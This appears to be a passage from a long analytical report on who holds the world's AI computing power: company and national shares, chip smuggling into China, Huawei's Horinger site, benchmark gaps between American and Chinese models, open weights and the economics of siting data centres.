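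OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The quarterly figure is about 80% of OpenAI's average planned spending per quarter, so Anthropic has closed much of the gap since 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold.

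Some of Anthropic's new hardware is easy to identify. Colossus 1 added about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and Project Rainier's Indiana campus added around 200,000 in the first half of 2026. Together, these additions equal 40% of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025. The 600,000 TPUs it expected in 2026 would add about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than that entire total.

In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of power capacity by the end of the year. That would roughly triple OpenAI's capacity and roughly quadruple Anthropic's, and their compute would grow even more because newer chips are more efficient. If the forecasts are right and the world's operating stock grows 2.6-fold, the two companies would use about 30% of it at the end of 2026, up from 18% a year earlier. Spending figures are consistent with such rapid growth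 but cannot confirm it, because rental prices rose by about 30% early in the year and a dollar bought less compute.

The distinction between owners and renters is also becoming less clear. SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026 but had only about 1.1 million left for its own AI laboratory after renting machines to Anthropic. Google, the largest owner, agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs from October.

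### A different unit for inference

All these shares depend on peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how many users a fleet can serve. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index uses Nvidia's much newer GB300 instead of the H100 as its unit.

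The choice of measure changes the results a lot. In one year, the world's stock of compute grew 2.6-fold by peak speed, while Li estimates that its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The industry therefore added 1.6 times its starting peak speed and 3.6 times its starting agent capacity, so an H100-equivalent of new chips provided, on average, 2.25 times as much agent capacity as an H100-equivalent of the older stock.

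A company with mostly recent chips could therefore have a considerably larger share of the world's inference capacity than of the world's H100-equivalents. OpenAI may be one, because by the end of 2025 most of its compute came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's. Google's position is harder to judge because three-quarters of its compute is in TPUs of several generations, with different memory and connections.

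The inference speed of even a single machine depends on how many requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies describes tests of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system by MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five, it produced only about 800 tokens per second, but 161 per user. A company that needs quick answers for a few customers could therefore rank the same two fleets in the opposite order from one that serves millions of customers who can wait.

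## Estimates of which countries hold AI chips

A government has authority over the data centres on its territory and the companies based there, but foreign companies often run or use those data centres. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a data centre in Norway run by a British cloud company, Nscale. Its customer was a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, which provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. These chips count as Norwegian by location, British by operator and Chinese by the user's parent company.

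### Location, ownership and access

Segal's shares, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which measures the performance of large AI clusters by location. But its dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total, so the shares are right only if it omitted American and Chinese clusters in equal proportion.

A modest difference in coverage between countries could change their estimated shares a lot. If China had 10% of the world's AI compute, and the researchers found a quarter of China's clusters but only 15% of everyone else's, China's share of the sample would be almost 16%. The sample could also understate China's share. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

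A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and data on domestic production instead of locating individual data centres. It finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This is probably a better guide to national totals than counting sites, though it depends on traders declaring their goods honestly. Site counts are also improving, and by September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

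China's share is much smaller when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The five American hyperscalers owned 71%, and CoreWeave and xAI bring the American total to at least 78%.

American companies own an estimated 78% of the world's AI compute, while 72% is located in the United States, because these companies also build abroad. The difference suggests that they own at least 6% of the world total in other countries, about as much as Chinese companies officially own anywhere. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover different periods.

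The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, projects in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026) that by the end of 2026 the top five American developers will have access to about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese developers. The national ratio is nearer eight to one. If both ratios are right, the top five developers' share of national compute is about a quarter larger in the US than in China. The institute wants US policy to widen the US lead, so it is not neutral, but its national ratio is close to the one in the import data.

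| Estimate | What it measures | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Location of large clusters, early 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, imports | Location of chips since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | National access, projected for end of 2026 | Not given here | Not given here | 8 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, owners | Nationality of owners, end of 2025 | At least 78% | Just over 5% | About 15 to 1 |

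The difference between these ratios amounts to about a year of growth at recent rates. If China's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently did, it would reach America's present level in 1.7 years from a gap of 5 to 1 and in 2.8 years from a gap of 15 to 1, though America's stock would also have grown by then.

China may struggle to grow that fast with its own chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, that could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. China's computing power therefore depends heavily on the foreign chips it can still buy, smuggle or rent.

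### Smuggled and rented chips

The ownership estimate leaves out chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that these totaled 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Chinese companies officially owned a little over 1 million. Adding the median brings China's total to about 1.7 million, or almost 9% of the world's AI compute. The low and high estimates would give shares of about 7% and 13%.

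Smuggling could therefore explain most of the difference between China's 5% share by ownership and its 10% share by location. Counting smuggled chips would also reduce the ownership ratio from 15 to 1 to about 9 to 1, close to the ratios in the import data and the Institute for Progress's projection.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimates how many were diverted to China from other countries mainly from public indictments and press reports, which cover only the smugglers someone has caught or noticed. Its estimate is somewhat higher than others, though the ranges overlap. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025 alone. That could represent many more H100-equivalents if a large number were recent models, since a single B200 counts as about 2.5.

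Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* provides some independent evidence by comparing Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, since an exporter has to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but has less reason to hide the goods from Chinese officials. If each H100-equivalent costs $40,000, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 of them, an eighth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

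*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), an investigation for the US nonprofit C4ADS, used Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to trace other likely smuggling routes. It identified purchases by universities, shipments through South-East Asia, and the owners behind a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny. These findings make large-scale smuggling more credible but do not narrow the range of estimates much.

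The import data may already include some smuggled chips, because Chinese customs recorded the Malaysian servers. Adding Epoch AI's smuggling estimate to the 10% share could therefore count the same chips twice.

Chips that Chinese users rent through foreign clouds raise a different problem, since they never enter China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that this remote access amounts to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway equal about 5,000 H100s, so reaching a million would take 200 deals of that size.

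A million H100-equivalents would be 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but only about 2% a year later if the stock grew 2.6-fold. The amount forecast for 2027 would also be about 2% of the stock if that growth continued. Renting abroad therefore adds usefully to Chinese developers' compute but falls far short of closing the gap.

The forecast may already be out of date. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced rules to stop overseas data centres from using advanced AI chips to serve companies headquartered in China (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). A Chinese company can probably keep using a smuggled chip in Shenzhen whatever Washington decides, but it may suddenly lose access to a chip it rents in Norway. An estimate of China's AI computing power should therefore give rented chips less weight than smuggled ones.

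Some signs suggest that compute is scarce in China. Lim describes November reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had begun to cut off long conversations and cap daily use for non-paying users.

Chinese companies had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including the median estimate for smuggled chips. OpenAI alone was using about as many. In principle, China's government could give one developer enough compute to rival a leading American laboratory, but it would have to take nearly all the chips from everyone else in the country, and some of those chips were probably not yet installed.

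### Horinger and Colossus 2

National totals also don't show how much individual data centres differ in size, which matters for very large training runs. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment gives a good idea of how much power its machines can draw.

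The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the buildings in the northern zone because they had so few cooling towers that they probably did not contain powerful AI chips. The remaining four buildings had much more cooling and could together support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Apparent water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured traces of moving fans suggested that the site was running. By November 2026, three of the four buildings were operating.

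The images could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened. They estimated that the site was using 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Each 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and the whole site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

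Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The share is between 3 and 12% across the range of estimates for Horinger, ignoring any uncertainty about Colossus 2.

Part of the difference comes from power and part from the chips:

computing capacity = power × computing capacity per unit of power

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated 946 megawatts for Colossus 2.

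| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 ÷ Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | About 480 | About 1,200 | 2.5 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 81,000 | About 1.1 million | 14 |

Colossus 2 has 14 times as much computing power as Horinger because it has 5.6 times as much electrical power and gets 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, electrical power accounts for about two-thirds of the gap and more efficient hardware for the rest. Horinger would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents if it used Colossus 2's hardware with its own 170 megawatts, and about 450,000 if it kept its own hardware but had Colossus 2's electrical power.

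China is shorter of chips than of electricity, and Cottier and Bye describe its energy as abundant. Horinger draws less power than Colossus 2 largely because Huawei has installed fewer chips there. Huawei would need about 1.5 million 910Cs to match Colossus 2 with those chips alone, but by the end of March 2026 it had sold only 907,000 to all its customers. US export controls are a major cause of the shortage.

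Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 megawatts of power in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's present capacity. Horinger's power would grow by a larger proportion than its computing capacity, so the site would have less computing capacity per megawatt than it does now.

Horinger is one of China's largest AI sites, and only two others that Cottier and Bye reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed it. The 14-to-1 gap between the largest sites is about twice the national gap in the import data, which suggests that China's compute is spread across smaller data centres. That spread matters less if developers use distributed training, and it hardly matters for inference.

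### Europe and the rest of the world

The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG that credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. This figure probably comes from the partial sample of clusters, because the same chart gives the United States 75% and China 15%. The EU's real share may be somewhat higher, since the import data leave 18% for all countries outside the United States and China, nearly twice as much as the cluster data. Germany, France and Japan led in traditional scientific computing but now play a marginal part in AI clusters, according to Epoch AI.

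Europe is stronger elsewhere in the supply chain, most obviously in lithography. A country's companies and its territory can also have very different roles. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the chain into 137 elements. They link Swiss companies to nine of these, but find production or operations in Switzerland for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one element, while four have production or operations in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of connection is enough to establish government control.

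Oxford researchers found AI chips in the public cloud regions of only 33 countries, and have divided those countries into two groups. In the "Compute North", cloud companies offer chips powerful enough to train advanced models, while the chips in the "Compute South" are more useful for running finished models. A country in the Compute South can run models for its own users on local chips, but would have to train a large model elsewhere unless it has suitable chips outside the public cloud.

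The Oxford census shows where cloud companies offer AI chips, which is useful to developers who want to rent them. It is a poor measure of national capacity because it counts a region with a thousand advanced chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out private data centres, such as those Meta uses for its own products. Richardson and colleagues add that the census ties a government's authority to its territory and does not consider other legal claims.

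Their own study of 775 projects looked at one such claim, based on the operator's nationality. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries and found some in 123. They first used an AI search tool to ask whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", then checked the underlying news articles, announcements and industry reports by hand. A company counted as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied chips or money.

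The projects represented $360 billion of existing and planned investment. Domestic companies were known to run only 11% of it, a far smaller share than American companies.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | About 0% |
| Domestic, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Negligible | About 0% |
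| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American-run projects were therefore about four times as expensive as the others on average. The American share of the total by value could be anywhere from 48%, if all the unidentified operators are local companies, to 84%, if they are all American. The search may also have distorted the sample. A question about sovereign projects could miss ordinary commercial data centres, many of which American companies run. However, large American investments are easier to find because they attract press coverage.

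Measured by value, American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. Only five countries had operators from both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. A government that hopes to play the United States and China off against each other would usually have to attract a new operator first.

An operator's nationality matters because both the United States and China have laws that can require their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Richardson and colleagues caution that control depends on enforcement, agreements between governments and the company's willingness to obey, as well as on a legal claim. For example, the host country can send police to the data center, while the operator's home government may be able to order the company to stop service.

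Governments should therefore be careful about what they call sovereign compute. A local data centre may protect a country against a broken undersea cable or a foreign cloud region with no spare capacity. It offers much less protection against an order from the US government if an American company runs it. A domestic operator would reduce that risk, but the country would still need foreign chips. The table understates this dependence because it counts a site full of Nvidia chips as domestic if a local company runs it.

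By a rough calculation, American authority could extend to about 81% of AI compute. The United States is home to 72%, and US companies abroad would add almost 9 percentage points if they operate 48% of the compute outside the United States and China, as they do by value in the 775 projects. Washington could use these operators to restrict chips that are already abroad, which a ban on new exports cannot do. But the host country could retaliate by threatening the companies' local staff and property.

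## Benchmark evidence on the gaps between leading developers and the rest

American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but anyone can download Chinese models that do almost as well as the best American ones on many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the strongest of these Chinese models was about three months behind, a surprisingly small gap given that the United States has roughly eight times as much compute as China.

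### From scores to months

To express a capability gap in months, analysts usually find the first date on which a leading model scored at least as high as the follower does now, then count the months since that date.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

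A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), when it was 52 days behind. The 52 days are a better measure of Moonshot's skill than the 64 days, which is how long everyone else had to wait for the weights.

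The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks on one scale. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity version of the index, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. OpenAI released these on 5 March and 23 April, so in mid-October GLM-5.3 was between 5.8 and 7.4 months behind. Linear interpolation between the two OpenAI scores gives 6.4 months. Barry reports a similar range in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, though some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

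The follower may need longer than this to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) put Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in July, but projected that Chinese models would take 8.6 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April. The second figure matters more to anyone hoping to use a lead before it disappears, although it is a forecast and much less certain.

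### Current gaps

The leading American developers are close together. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Claude Fable 5.1 also had 166, so Google was at least six weeks behind when it released Argon on 13 October. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress at that rate.

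Google owns more AI compute than any other company, yet its models have trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's for most of 2026, so compute alone does not determine who leads.

Some tests show much wider gaps. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, gives models 60 software tasks that require engineering judgement as well as correct code. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 31.1%, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 16.7% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 16.1%.

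Estimates of the average gap between open-weight and closed models mostly fall between three and five months. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long:

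2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that on Artificial Analysis's main index it fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend and projected that the gap would reach zero on that date. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days using a related index. Dborin had warned that the trend might mislead, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout.

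Followers have tended to be further behind in cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a Claude model nearly seven months older. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

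In a later test, the institute found a gap of about five months. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's model matched an Anthropic model from June on three harder networks, though neither could complete the hardest one.

### Why the gaps are smaller than the difference in compute

A rough calculation shows how large a gap we might expect. Suppose performance depends on compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Each country's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition. The product then grows about 6.6-fold a year. A country with an eighth as much compute should therefore be about 13 months behind:

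ln 8 ÷ ln 6.6 = 1.1 years

Most measured gaps are less than half that. One reason is that a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much a developer puts into a single model. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute vary greatly among models with similar scores.

| Model | Release | Training operations | ECI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 trillion trillion | 126 |
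| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 trillion trillion | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 trillion trillion | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 trillion trillion | 148 |

Moonshot trained its model with little more than a quarter of GPT-4's compute, and the model scored 22 points higher. It also matched Grok 4 with about 1% of the compute, though Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 and GPT-5 figures speculative. More efficient training clearly helps followers, but it cannot by itself explain the small gap, because the leaders can use the same improvements on more chips.

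Followers also avoid repeating many of the leaders' failed experiments. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. China's DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, other developers knew where to direct their research. Published papers and open-weight models also make imitation easier, though they help the leaders too.

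Distillation is a more direct form of imitation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. Nobody outside those companies knows how much this improved their models.

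Uneven abilities may be a sign of distillation, because a model trained on another's answers might well be weak where the other refused to answer. In July, The Decoder noted that Kimi K3 came close to the leaders on popular benchmarks but was far behind in cyberattacks and mathematics. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested its cyber abilities. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). But Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better in cyber tests only three months later, so the weakness was not hard for Moonshot to fix.

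The benchmarks themselves can also make a gap look small. The ECI assumes that a model's score depends on its capability and on the benchmark's difficulty. A common formula for this is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here, s measures how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose s is 0.2 and two models have capabilities of 155 and 163. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 130, they would score 99.3% and 99.9%. On one with a difficulty of 160, they would score 27% and 65%. An index with too many easy benchmarks would make the two models look almost equal.

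Kimi K3's estimated lag behind the US frontier depended heavily on the index used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* put it at 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's main index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems. The gap on the ECI was about three times as large. Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks included none for cybersecurity or long documents.

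Developers can also train their models for particular tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are secret. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. This is good evidence that public scores make open models look better than they are, although the private benchmarks may also test different skills.

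Raschka points out that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public did not get Claude Fable 5, a model of similar strength, until 9 June. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Claude Fable 5 in February, Amazon's Ergo was 282 days behind, not 177. Chinese developers may hold back models too, but they have fewer chips to train and test them on.

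A gap of only a few months may therefore partly reflect the leaders' decisions about what to release. The gap could also grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) argues that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. Kimi's 93-day gap on the Progress Index would have to triple to reach that level. Today's scores do not rule this out, because they reflect chips and training data that developers obtained months ago. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead because they can train models directly on feedback from their users.

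### Equal scores and unequal numbers of copies

A benchmark measures what one copy of a model can do, but a company or country with more chips can run more copies. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which fill 3 terabytes of memory at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a user would need at least 38 of them to hold a single copy. That copy could serve many people at once, but a small organisation would still struggle to afford the chips.

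Suppose two countries have equally good models, and each copy needs 40 H100-equivalents. A country that devotes 8 million H100-equivalents to them can run 200,000 copies, while one that devotes a million can run 25,000. If the work divides easily, the first country can write eight times as much software or run eight times as many AI researchers, so it could move ahead even though both countries' models have the same benchmark scores.

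Cheaper models could reduce this advantage. AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models always solved. If these prices reflected computing use, an eightfold advantage in chips would shrink to about a 3.2-fold advantage in completed tasks. But Anthropic's price may include a higher profit margin, and the strongest Chinese models are no longer so cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 at $0.94 a task and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04.

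Some uses of AI, including some cyberattacks, require only a few copies of a model rather than a national stock of chips. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 study published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. In an isolated test, the model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but the Firefox tests support their finding. Anthropic's partners had used those months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and could have checked more software with more chips.

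### American companies that use Chinese models

The House committees examined three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They use the models for customer support, coding and inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

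The companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. The committees also concluded that American developers offered no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after their report, but it was about three months behind Kimi, according to Raschka's figures.

These three examples cannot show what share of American businesses use Chinese models. That share would be hard to measure, because a company can adapt and rename a model and then build it into another product. Airbnb's customers, for instance, would have no obvious way to tell they were talking to Qwen.

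The committees' chairmen compare this dependence to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove and replace. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it if Alibaba stops cooperating, and can test a replacement alongside it without removing any equipment. But the chairmen say that replacing a model can take months, and a hidden flaw in its training could survive in every customised copy.

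Chinese developers have more influence over future versions of their models than over those already downloaded. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If a company builds a customer-support assistant on a model three months behind the leaders and then loses access to updates, it will be 15 months behind a year later unless it improves the model itself or finds another supplier. The assistant will still work, but the company may lose business to competitors with better ones.

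### How downloadable weights change a platform's control

A company that sells access to a closed model can raise its price, monitor its use, change it without asking, or withdraw it. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses most of these powers over people who already have them. AISI points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to enforce safeguards, because users can remove them and share copies. The developer therefore cannot suddenly cut off a hospital that relies on the model or an attacker who misuses it.

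Rohozinski argues in *Sovereignty by Download* that Chinese model weights let countries build AI under their own jurisdiction instead of accepting terms that an American president could change. Smaller models make this fairly practical. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

Users of the largest open-weight models usually still need a cloud company to run them. If that company refuses, the customer can take the weights to a competitor, which isn't possible with a closed model that only one cloud offers. Open weights therefore reduce the power of individual clouds much more than that of a government with authority over all of them.

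Chip makers could even gain, as in the earlier monopoly example, because free models leave customers with more money to spend on the hardware that runs them. Every copy of a model, Chinese or American, needs chips and memory.

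## Siting models and the record of energy-rich hosts

AI chips also need a site with enough electricity, and governments from Abu Dhabi to Helsinki hope to provide one. A host's bargaining power depends on what it can offer that other places cannot. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, estimates how much the same data centre would be worth to its owner in each of ten countries. It uses these estimates to argue that democracies should build AI infrastructure together and avoid relying too heavily on the Gulf.

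### A data centre in ten countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre that uses Nvidia's GB200 chips and belongs to a hyperscaler that pays for it in cash. For each country, they add up twelve years of revenue and subtract the cost of equipment, construction, power, staff and taxes. They then add the value of the business at the end of that period, which they estimate at eight times its yearly earnings. They discount future amounts by about 6% a year after inflation. By this method, the American data centre is worth roughly $10 billion.

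They then change one condition at a time to see how much value the American site loses.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | About $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| On-site gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
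| Federal tax rules no longer let the owner deduct equipment costs at once | $61 million |

Electricity matters less than many governments assume. The data centre earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, while running 100 megawatts costs about $6 million a month at $80 per megawatt-hour. Doubling the price of power would cost the owner about $441 million over the life of the data centre, which implies that the original power bill is also about $441 million. Free electricity would therefore make up for a delay of less than ten months.

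Cheap land and labour matter even less. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the initial cost and sell for about the same price everywhere. If everything else costs a quarter less in one country, the owner saves only 5% of the initial cost.

Most of the loss from a delay seems to come from discounting. If a business worth $10 billion starts a year late and nothing else changes, its owner loses:

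$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) = $566 million

This is close to the $550 million in the table, but the result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 4%, the loss would be $385 million, less than the cost of doubled electricity prices. At 10%, it would be $909 million. A government fund with cheap capital may therefore care less about speed than the table suggests. A frontier developer probably cares more, because a late data centre also delays its next model.

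### Time to power

Countries differ greatly in time to power, the time from a project's approval until its chips are running. The last column below shows each country's difference from the United States, valued at $550 million a year.

| Country | Time to power | Value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | $92 million more |
| United States | 24 months | None |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | $458 million less |
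| South Korea | 40 months | $733 million less |
| Germany | 42 months | $825 million less |

The biggest problem for most developers is connecting to the grid. Many American developers avoid the wait for a connection by installing gas turbines on site, which can save a year or more. But on-site power is expensive, and it suits sites of a few hundred megawatts better than the largest ones. Turbines are also in short supply, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. In the UAE, AI projects get power quickly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put them first.

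These times largely determine where each country ranks. The UAE comes first and the United States second. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second.

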